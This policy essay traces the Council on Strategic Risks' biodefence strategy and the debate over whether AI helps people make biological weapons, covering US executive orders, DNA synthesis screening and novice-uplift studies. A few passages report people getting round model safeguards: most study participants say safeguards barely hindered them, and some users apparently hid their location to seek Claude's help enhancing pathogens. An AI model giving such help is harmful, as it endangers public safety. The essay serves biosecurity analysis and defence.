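# The Council on Strategic Risks on AI and biological threats

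## 2017 to 2022: CSR and its strategy against biological weapons

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan security policy institute in Washington. Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded it in 2017, and its staff work on biological, nuclear and climate threats and how these make one another worse. Its institutes are the Center for Climate and Security, the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons and the Converging Risks Lab. Since 2023 CSR's staff have also written about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone make a biological weapon, and what governments and companies should do about that. By then CSR already had a defensive strategy against such weapons, based on the idea that an attacker has little reason to start an outbreak if the target country can spot it early and treat people quickly.

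A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin released on purpose to do harm. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited them since 1975, but it has no mechanism for checking that its members comply. Since 1915, 23 countries have had or probably had a biological weapons programme, according to a study cited in Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues), an essay collection commissioned by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Japanese terrorist cult Aum Shinrikyo also attempted several large biological attacks in the 1990s, but all of them failed.

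Two former Pentagon officials shaped CSR's biological work in its early years. Christine Parthemore, who had advised the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, became chief executive in January 2020 while also directing the Nolan Center, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020). Andy Weber, a senior fellow, had been that assistant secretary from 2009 to 2014. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state for arms control from 2022 to 2025, is now chief executive, according to *Mallory Stewart*, a profile by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

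### From a workshop to a budget request

In August 2019 CSR and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop called "Making Bioweapons Obsolete". The guests included Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, and Robert Kadlec, then the US health department's head of emergency preparedness. Singh, Parthemore and Weber (2020) warn in *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* that their account reflects neither a consensus nor the official views of the two hosts. Only the closing section, where the organisers give their own conclusions, is therefore good evidence of what CSR's people thought.

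Participants at the workshop mostly discussed AI's benefits. Many were excited about using it to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics), and participants also discussed using it to tell a natural outbreak from an attack. The organisers were warier, and listed the convergence of biotechnology with AI among the developments that could create risks "we have not encountered before". They wanted the next workshop to look at the dangers and the benefits separately.

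Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, CSR published "Confronting Systemic Security Risks", a four-page briefer for whoever won. PreventionWeb's *Confronting systemic security risks proposals for the next U.S. administration* (2020) describes an action plan with steps for the first 100 days and the first year. As the Center for Climate and Security's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* (2020) shows, CSR gave most prominence to an organisational proposal, a dedicated White House strategy for biological, climate and nuclear threats together. The strategy would combine analysis from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with early warning from diplomats and development experts. For detail on biological threats, CSR referred readers to two of its earlier papers, one on making bioweapons obsolete and one on detecting and mapping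 pathogens.

In April 2021 a CSR report called for a much larger Chemical and Biological Defense Program, the Pentagon office that develops vaccines, treatments and detectors for the armed forces. Its budget had peaked at $2.2 billion in 2006 and since fallen below $1.4 billion. CSR wanted at least $2 billion within a year and $6.5 to $7 billion a year after that, according to Defense News' *After COVID, are billions in biodefense needed to deter adversaries* (2021). Parthemore and her co-authors feared that America's poor response to COVID-19 might tempt other governments towards biological weapons, and she told Defense News that heavy investment would let the country say "you'll never be able to hit us this hard ever again". Later that year Weber and Teran (2021), writing for the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, set out CSR's wider demand for $10 billion a year for the Pentagon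 and another $10 billion a year for the health department over ten years, a total of $200 billion.

### The argument for deterrence by denial

Parthemore and Weber (2021) explain the reasoning behind these figures most clearly in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks in which they argue for changing US policy. Governments usually deter attacks by threatening punishment, whereas deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim.

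They argue that a hostile government would use a biological weapon on a large scale to cause mass casualties and disruption, and that its success depends heavily on how long the victims take to notice and respond. New technology can shorten that time. If the time becomes short enough, and the hostile government can see that it has, the weapon offers little and still carries a risk of retaliation. The sensible choice is then not to use the weapon, and preferably not to build it.

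The strategy starts with early warning, which requires laboratories to identify a new pathogen quickly and follow its spread. Parthemore and Weber thought genetic sequencing, with help from AI, was making this realistic. They also wanted routine sequencing of wastewater on ships, at military bases and around large cities, to detect infections before people have symptoms. Tests and treatments come next. South Korea had a COVID-19 test within two weeks. In the United States, one vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval together took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. This speed came from platform technologies such as mRNA, which let manufacturers keep the same production process and change only the part specific to the disease. For known threats such as anthrax, the United States can vaccinate people and place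 antibiotics in advance.

What they asked for was modest in form, since they thought the strategy needed no large new programmes:

- The Pentagon should write deterrence by denial into its biodefence posture review, the national defence strategy and the mission statement of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program.
- It should reverse recent budget cuts, including a cut of nearly 45 percent to the Biological Threat Reduction Program, which works with partner countries.
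- It should hold more exercises like Able Response, which US and South Korean forces ran between 2011 and 2015, partly so that North Korea would doubt the value of an attack.
- The White House should stop relying on nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks.

They addressed no request to Congress, although the money would have to come from there.

The COVID-19 death toll cited in the article weakens its argument. More than 650,000 Americans had died by the time it was published, despite the fastest vaccine development in history. Parthemore and Weber blame politics for much of this and say the strategy will be credible only when Americans and their leaders are united against biological threats, which is a demanding condition. An adversary deciding whether an attack would work will look at what happened and is unlikely to care whether laboratories or politicians were at fault.

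### Objections, and the terrorist who does not weigh costs

Al Mauroni, director of the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, replied within about two weeks, quoting the article's phrases and rejecting its conclusion. In *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, Mauroni (2021) explained that deterrence succeeds only if the adversary believes the defence will hold, and he saw little reason for anyone to believe that. The United States had approved vaccines against two of the ten agents at the top of its list. "Early warning" meant learning of a release one or two days afterwards, when people had already been exposed. Hundreds of cities had no protection. He regarded Operation Warp Speed (the US vaccine effort) and Able Response as ways to reduce casualties, which he did not count as denial. He wanted to keep the threat of punishment as the main deterrent.

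Mauroni sets a very high standard, a defence that would convince an adversary that any attack anywhere would fail, whereas Parthemore and Weber need only make mass casualties unlikely. His count of vaccines also matters less if platforms can produce a new one on demand. His point about detection is harder to answer, because a platform is no use until someone knows there is an outbreak.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, goes further in her chapter of the collection by Bertherat and colleagues. She lists five conditions for a credible defence: rapid detection, a public health system that can endure a long emergency, a drug industry that can adapt quickly, coordination at every level of government, and public cooperation. COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked them. She argues that claiming to be ready anyway could encourage the weapons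 it is meant to deter. Foreign governments may mistake Pentagon biodefence for a weapons programme, especially when it involves laboratories abroad. Constant talk of how easy biological weapons are to make has already done damage, since al-Qaeda's deputy leader gave American statements of that kind as the reason for the group's interest in a 1999 memo. She recommends instead advertising how hard the weapons are to make and leaving biodefence to civilian agencies.

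Parthemore and Weber write almost entirely about states, and their reasoning fits states best. A failed attack would set back a government's aims, but a group that wants mass death for its own sake may accept poor odds because it loses little by failing. This problem had come up at a CSR workshop two years earlier. In their comparison of terrorists with states, Singh and colleagues noted that a terrorist has "nothing to hold at risk", which makes threats of punishment weak, and listed a plausible defence as a possible deterrent for both. Some participants thought a plausible defence might be enough. Others replied that attackers may not reason fully logically, or may act in desperation whether or not the weapon would have a mass effect. The 2021 article does not discuss this disagreement.

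In the NTI collection, Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane instead propose keeping materials, equipment and expertise out of such groups' hands. Mauroni likewise reports that scholars see more promise in denying terrorists resources. Parthemore and Weber do include limits on access to dangerous materials in their strategy, but only as one item in a list near the end. Deterrence by denial therefore probably wouldn't deter terrorists of this kind. The defences are still worth having, because a vaccine protects people whatever the attacker's intentions. Weber and Teran give the example of smallpox, for which the United States stockpiled enough vaccine for every citizen, turning a catastrophic threat into a problem of distribution. They admit that distribution could go badly and that some people would refuse the vaccine.

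The newest challenge is *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026. In it, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and J. Michael McQuade argue that denial and punishment are both "increasingly insufficient", because AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people abilities that only state programmes once had. They would replace both with "deterrence by resilience", which aims to lower an adversary's confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage.

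That does not seem to differ in principle from what Parthemore and Weber proposed. Both plans include wastewater monitoring, genetic sequencing, vaccine platforms and regular exercises. CSR could therefore reply that the Harvard report shows denial needs more parts but does not refute the idea. Still, the additions are substantial. They include a national capability to trace an attack to its source, federal rules for advanced AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders, and the last two act before any outbreak begins. INSS's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, points to the same gap, calling denial's "reactive stance" its basic limitation. Even excellent detectors may miss a new agent, and countermeasures take time to make and deliver.

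The Pentagon has since taken up part of the idea but still threatens punishment. In March 2026 it presented a framework for deterring biological weapons. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes officials discussing a "denial defense" and better ways to identify attackers and hold them accountable. The main speaker was Kadlec, an assistant secretary of war who had led the session on solutions at CSR's 2019 workshop. He warned that anyone who uses biological weapons "will regret their choice".

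### Two kinds of AI tool

Parthemore and Weber mention AI once in their 2021 article, published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, as an aid to early warning. Separating two kinds of tool makes it easier to see what AI might do for an attacker. Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford University made this distinction in a paper that named the second kind.

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, that predicts or proposes biological designs. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that LLMs mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, because they can explain and combine existing knowledge for someone without training,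 while design tools mainly increase the harm that skilled people could do, because they may make it possible to create agents worse than any found in nature. LLMs could also make design tools easier to operate, which would enable more people to cause this greater harm.

In 2023, Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and argued that evidence for them should measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. In one exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and obtained worrying information. No second group tried the same task with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the result was due to AI.

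Much of the dispute over LLMs concerns skill that people do not write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that this skill is the real barrier to biological weapons, that it takes years of laboratory practice to acquire, and that a chatbot cannot teach it. Sandbrink agrees about physical skill, such as handling laboratory instruments, but thinks AI could help with the rest, including the small adjustments that experienced scientists can describe but seldom publish.

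Sandbrink's preferred safeguard was synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check what sequence is being ordered and who is ordering it before a digital design becomes physical material. Some companies already did this voluntarily, but he wanted it to be compulsory and saw Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, as a first step. He also warned that design tools could weaken checks that rely on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so screening would have to improve along with the tools.

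LLMs and biological design tools pose different problems for CSR's strategy. If LLMs lead more people with little training and unclear aims to pursue biological weapons, deterrence would be less effective, and screening would matter more because it can stop an attack before there is anything to detect. Sandbrink notes that states have held back from using biological weapons partly because the effects were so uncertain. Design tools could make these weapons more predictable, and so more appealing to states. They might also produce a weapon that no existing vaccine or test covers. Parthemore and Weber propose vaccine platforms for that case, but even at the record speed they cite, a population would wait 11 months for a vaccine.

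## 2023 and 2024: CSR's analysis of AI and the US executive order

In 2023 CSR's biological work was still mostly about the defences that deterrence by denial requires. The Center for Climate and Security's *Giving Tuesday and CSR Successes in 2023* (2023), a fundraising letter sent to CSR's supporters at the end of November, listed the year's highlights. In September the Nolan Center launched a Biodefense Scorecard, which tracks where policy is strengthening or lagging, and when the letter was sent it was about to add a tracker for biodefence budgets. CSR also held a workshop in September with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on biomanufacturing for severe biological events. Manufacturing matters to CSR's strategy because vaccines must be produced in quantity to protect people.

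CSR also claimed some influence on the Pentagon's first Biodefense Posture Review, published that summer. It told supporters that the review reflected "many priorities CSR has helped to push", including early warning, exercises and work with other countries. Parthemore and Weber had asked for early warning and more exercises in 2021. But an organisation asking for donations has reason to overstate its influence, and after COVID-19 the Pentagon could well have reached the same priorities without CSR's help.

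President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 four weeks before the letter went out, but CSR mentioned neither the order nor AI in the letter. If CSR's staff believed they had helped shape the order, the letter was an obvious place to say so, so the omission is weak evidence against their having influenced it. The omission doesn't show whether they approved of the order.

In December, Saskia Popescu and other experts at the Nolan Center published a post on that year's meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Pandora Report (2023), a biodefence newsletter, quotes its introduction, which describes a growing threat "augmented by rapidly converging complimentary technologies". AI would fit that description, but the introduction does not mention it. Popescu and her colleagues were more concerned with verification, getting more African countries to join and apply the treaty, and a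 proposed International Agency for Biological Safety. They described preparedness as an investment that reinforces deterrence by denial. Other groups were already writing about AI directly. The same issue of the newsletter includes an explainer on AI and biological risk from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and six policy proposals collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

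### What the order required on biology

CSR's strategy mostly concerns what happens once an outbreak has begun, while the executive order's main biosecurity provisions address earlier stages, namely the AI model and the purchase of DNA. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* calls section 4.4, which is entirely about limiting biological risk, the most consequential part of the order for biotechnology.

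That section began with two assessments. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI could help to counter them. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. As the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out, the study had to cover:

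- how AI can increase biological risks, including the risks from generative models trained on biological data, and how to reduce them;
- whether biological data that the government owns or pays for, especially data on pathogens, creates a security risk when developers train models on it;
- how AI can reduce biological risks, and how the government could coordinate data and computing power for that purpose;
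- any other concerns and opportunities where AI meets synthetic biology.

The third item is closest to CSR's interest in early warning and medical countermeasures. *Enhancing Biosecurity with AI Agents*, a report from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, quotes this item and notes that little work existed on developing AI that improves biosecurity without adding to the danger. The National Academies delivered their study in March 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats*, its subjects included designing toxins and other biomolecules and modifying known pathogens to make them more harmful.

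### Screening through the buyer

The order used research funding to encourage DNA companies to screen their customers, but did not require them to do so. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening, and agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make it a condition of their grants. Anyone using such a grant to buy synthetic DNA or RNA would have to choose a supplier that followed the framework, which the supplier could show with a simple attestation.

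The science office published the framework in April 2024. The office asked suppliers to check the sequence and the customer, report suspicious orders, keep records and state publicly that they complied. The framework also applied to companies that make benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. CSET reviewed the first round of actions due under the executive order that same month.

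A president can attach conditions to federal grants much more easily than he can regulate a whole industry, which requires a law from Congress. But someone planning an attack is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, and a privately funded buyer could still go to a company that did no screening. The condition could affect such a buyer only indirectly, if enough suppliers wanted federally funded customers and found it simplest to screen everyone. That would probably work better with large suppliers that sell to universities than with small or foreign ones that don't. Sandbrink had reason to call the order only a first step. The order has since been revoked, but a later order renewed the condition, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

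CSR's strategy is weakest against terrorists whom good defences would not discourage. Screening DNA orders would help against them, but only if they need to place an order and the supplier recognises the danger.

### The reporting thresholds

Section 4.2 required companies developing sufficiently powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a system. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on certain dangers. The first danger listed was that a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

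The order measured power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. The general threshold was 1,000 times the biological one, so a computing cluster that needed 100 days to reach the first would reach the second in 2.4 hours.

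In practice, the lower threshold for biological models determined which kind of AI tool the government would hear about first. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That is more than ten times the biological threshold but only about one percent of the general one, so a single limit of 10^26 would not have covered it. The lower threshold makes sense if design tools are expected to be dangerous at a much smaller size than LLMs, because all of their training goes into biology.

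Still, a count of operations is a crude measure of danger. A small design tool trained on the most sensitive data could fall below the 10^23 threshold and do more damage than a large one trained on harmless proteins. That threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so an LLM trained on a great deal of biology but even more ordinary text came under the higher one. Companies that crossed either threshold only had to report it. The order did not require them to pass a test before releasing a model or to restrict who could use it.

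Testing before release remained voluntary. In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, which the order had called for. The memorandum made the Commerce Department the main point of contact for companies willing to have their most advanced models tested before release, including for biosecurity risks (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary preliminary tests.

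### The sceptical case

When Biden signed the order, there was little evidence that LLMs meaningfully helped attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) reported preliminary findings from the research organisation RAND that LLMs could produce worrying text. It left to further research whether this text would help anyone carry out an attack.

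RAND published its answer in January 2024. It had 12 teams of three people play attackers and plan a biological attack. Each of four scenarios went to three teams, one with only the internet and two with the internet and one of two LLMs. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Experts then judged how feasible each plan was, both biologically and as an operation, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with an LLM and those made without. The LLMs did produce some troubling answers, but these mostly matched what was already on the internet.

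This study was a better test than the student exercise that Sandbrink had discussed, because it had a comparison group. But it was small and tested models from 2023. With only four teams limited to the internet, differences between teams could easily have hidden a moderate benefit from LLMs. The teams wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so the study could not settle whether AI helps with the practical skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the real barrier.

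OpenAI ran a larger trial, also published in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants with access to its GPT-4 model answered questions about creating biological threats slightly more accurately than those with the internet alone, by 0.88 points out of ten among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant. Neither study found a significant uplift, but neither could rule out a small effect, and OpenAI's results weakly suggested one.

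In December 2024 Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that the research on LLMs and biological design tools was young, often speculative and weak in its methods, and that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, which sells LLMs, but their criticism of the methods was largely fair. They did not claim that future models would be safe, and asked for more rigorous tests. Later tests found more evidence of risk. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, by May 2025 OpenAI expected its models to reach "high risk" soon, and Anthropic had measured a 2.53-fold improvement in people using Claude Opus 4 for relevant tasks.

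If the sceptics were right about the models of 2024, the main danger still came from states with trained scientists, the attackers Parthemore and Weber designed their strategy to address. Early warning and fast vaccine production would be worth funding whether or not the sceptics were right. The case for making screening and model safeguards compulsory is weaker if they were right, because much of it depends on AI enabling attackers who could not have succeeded without its help.

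## 2025 and 2026: CSR's later work, new evidence and new US policy

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next two years CSR's staff worked more directly on AI, but still spent much of their time on early warning, manufacturing and budgets. The best record of this work is a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations describe their own recent activities, so it is good evidence of what CSR did but much weaker evidence that the work had any effect.

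### Early warning and manufacturing in 2025

CSR's Global Biosecurity Accelerator brings officials and experts from different countries together to improve their defences. In 2025 it and the Bundeswehr Institute for Microbiology, a German military laboratory, hosted the accelerator's first international fellows, who were mid-career professionals, and a meeting called the Berlin Biosecurity Dialogue. The meeting's subject was new capabilities for early warning, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025). Early warning was also the first step in the strategy Parthemore and Weber proposed four years earlier. Susanne Riegraf, deputy to the German government's commissioner for disarmament and arms control, opened the meeting with remarks on deterring biological weapons.

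That September CSR also took part in a NATO biodefence panel in Lisbon with the US Army, Portuguese partners and CEPI, an international partnership that develops vaccines. CEPI promoted its 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. That is less than a third of the 11 months COVID-19 vaccines took, and achieving it would make deterrence by denial much more credible.

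In Washington, CSR held an event with the new BIOtech Caucus in the House of Representatives on supply chain weaknesses and biomanufacturing. Representative Chrissy Houlahan closed the event with remarks on using American innovation to strengthen biotechnology and biomanufacturing. CSR also published an initial analysis of biodefence spending in the president's 2026 budget request. CSR did not mention AI in its summary of these activities.

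A different part of the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), the Converging Risks Lab, runs the *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The fellowship is open to mid-career professionals with experience in national security and in AI or other emerging technology. Applications were open in October 2025. The fellowship is part of a joint project on national security and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

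In the call, CSR says it is concerned that AI may advance faster than policymakers can prepare for it, and that it wants decision-makers to keep up so that humans stay in control. This concern is broader than biological weapons. The fellowship is entirely about AI, but it reveals little about what CSR thinks AI will do for someone planning an attack with a virus.

### AI and biology together in 2026

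By the following summer CSR was working on the two subjects together. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists six recent activities, of which two were directly about AI and biological risk:

- On 21 May CSR led an interactive scenario about an AI-enabled biological threat for the Congressional Staff Association.
- Crystal Grant of CSR advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, on changing antitrust policy so that AI companies can address biological risks.

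The scenario went to the staff of Congress, an audience that Parthemore and Weber's requests of 2021 had passed over.

Grant covers a narrower and more unusual subject, antitrust law. Competing companies have to be careful about sharing information on customers or agreeing on what they will refuse to sell, because competition authorities may suspect collusion. Someone banned by one AI company for asking about biological weapons can therefore go to another that knows nothing about it. Clearer antitrust rules could remove one reason for companies to keep quiet, but would not make anyone share a warning. If companies did share warnings, one company's mistake could shut honest biologists out of several services.

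At the accelerator's next meeting, held in Warsaw on 17 and 18 June with Poland's defence ministry, officials and experts also discussed the risks and opportunities of AI in biology, along with partnerships with industry, hybrid threats and the role of resilience in deterrence. CSR was evidently already discussing whether its own theory of deterrence needed to cover how well a society withstands an attack, two months before the Belfer Center published its proposal for "deterrence by resilience".

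On 26 June Grant, Harshini Mukundan and Parthemore published a report on the role of data in biotechnology and biosecurity. Biological design tools are trained on such data, so limiting access to the most sensitive data might make the tools less dangerous. But early-warning systems need plenty of data to recognise an unusual outbreak, so a rule that restricted pathogen data too tightly could weaken the defences that CSR has spent years promoting.

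CSR did two other things that summer. Kyle Wilgus analysed biodefence in the 2027 budget request, and CSR added France, Latvia and NATO to the Global Biosecurity Tracker, which follows what governments and organisations do on biosecurity. Parthemore is no longer chief executive but still runs the Nolan Center. Catalyze's announcement of an online seminar, *Frontiers in Biosecurity*, lists her on a panel about how AI is changing biological risk and where philanthropists could help.

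### What LLMs add for a beginner

Sandbrink's claim that LLMs would let more people cause harm can be tested, whereas the warning about AI and biotechnology from CSR's 2019 workshop was too general to test. Two controlled studies relevant to Sandbrink's claim were published in 2026, and their results differed depending on what participants had to do.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer. Some had access to LLMs and the rest had only the internet. The problems came from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. The researchers had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the beginners with LLMs did better than the experts on three of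 them.

This is far more uplift than RAND or OpenAI had found with 2023 models. The LLMs often scored higher alone than the beginners did using them, so people who are better at using LLMs might gain more. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. But the study included no laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to use LLMs or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the LLM group, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

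The detailed results are less reassuring than the main result. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (a large increase). Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

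Together, the two studies support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill is a separate barrier, and give some support to Sandbrink's expectation that AI would help with part of laboratory work. Neither study tested trained scientists, or a group that kept trying for a year after its first failures. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. I expect a repeat with current models would find more uplift, though it is hard to guess how much more in laboratory work.

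### Misuse reports and AI-designed viruses

The volunteers in these trials had no wish to hurt anyone. Evidence about real users comes from the companies. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

They are weaker evidence of planned attacks. Anthropic does not offer Claude in every country, so some users may have hidden their location just to get access, and scientists sometimes enhance pathogens for legitimate research. The five are also only the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish. A company can't monitor people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. Sentinel Bio, a fund that works on pandemic risks, has set up an organisation called BioTrust to help companies that host models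 check who their customers are.

Biological design tools have also advanced, and scientists have now used AI to produce new viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) cites this as a reason to build several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are "demonstrably effective". The result is relevant to Sandbrink's other concern, that design tools would increase the harm skilled people could do. A new virus is still far from being a weapon, which would have to infect people, spread and survive release.

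The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, makes the related point that someone must physically make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. It also quotes Jennifer Doudna, a guest at CSR's 2019 workshop, who said in June 2026 that innovation in biology was still "in the domain of human beings". That is limited comfort, since an attacker could copy something already known to be dangerous instead of inventing something new.

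New viruses make early warning harder because tests designed for known diseases may miss them. The routine sequencing that Parthemore and Weber recommended at least gives analysts a chance to notice an unfamiliar virus. Blueprint Biosecurity, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, is now seeking research proposals on detection that does not depend on knowing the pathogen beforehand.

### What became of CSR's requests

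Early warning has made some progress in US policy. The president's 2026 budget request included $50 million for a planned "Biothreat Radar", according to Tessa and Anemone in an entry by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on detecting pandemics. Congress must approve the money before it can be spent, and the amount is 0.25% of the $20 billion a year that Weber and Teran had wanted for all biodefence.

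The Pentagon adopted "denial defense" as policy in March 2026, and a later administration can change it. Grant's proposal to the FTC is advice that the commission can ignore.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also supports CSR's priorities. Its *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to the commission's list of technology priorities after a public meeting on AI in June. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, all long-standing CSR interests. It also asks for better ways to trace an attack to its source, evaluation and safeguards for AI models, and synthesis screening that can adapt to new threats. These recommendations are also non-binding.

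### Screening after the revocation

Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended its instructions to agencies, including the requirement that developers report their largest training runs. Federal policy on synthesis screening continued under a new order, Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework within 90 days. Agencies would then require their grant recipients to follow the framework, as under Biden's order, and a recipient who broke the rules could lose access to federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

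That is a stronger penalty than anything in Biden's order, but it depends on a framework for agencies to enforce, and the 90-day deadline for a new one passed in August 2025 without one. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. It proposed that DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that the government evaluate advanced AI models for biological risks. The plan is a statement of policy and creates no legal duty by itself. Neither measure closed the gap for privately funded buyers.

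Only Congress can readily close that gap. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, called on it to do so in an open letter, Robert Hart reported for The Verge. DNA suppliers and national security experts also signed. Two senior fellows and the president of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, helped to organise the letter. The signatories wanted Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory before its session ended.

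AI companies have an interest in this remedy because it puts the legal burden on DNA suppliers rather than on their own models. But the suppliers who signed would bear that burden, and a law would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

CSR does not seem to have played a prominent part in the letter. Its entry in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* does not mention the letter, while Sentinel Bio and the Foundation for American Innovation both use the same issue to describe their involvement. This is weak evidence that CSR did not sign as an organisation, and it does not show whether individual staff signed.

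A screening law's effectiveness would depend on the screening software. Researchers including staff of IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that works on biosecurity standards, found that screening software could detect AI-designed proteins but needed a patch to do so reliably. IBBIS has since opened a service that evaluates screening tools against a standard test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so regulators can compare them. An American law would also not reach suppliers abroad unless they wanted American customers. IBBIS is working on screening outside the US too, and *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (2026) describes a two-day workshop IBBIS held in Brasília on screening in Brazil and the rest of Latin America.

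In August 2026 the Belfer Center was still recommending that the United States make screening compulsory. Any screening bill that the present Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.
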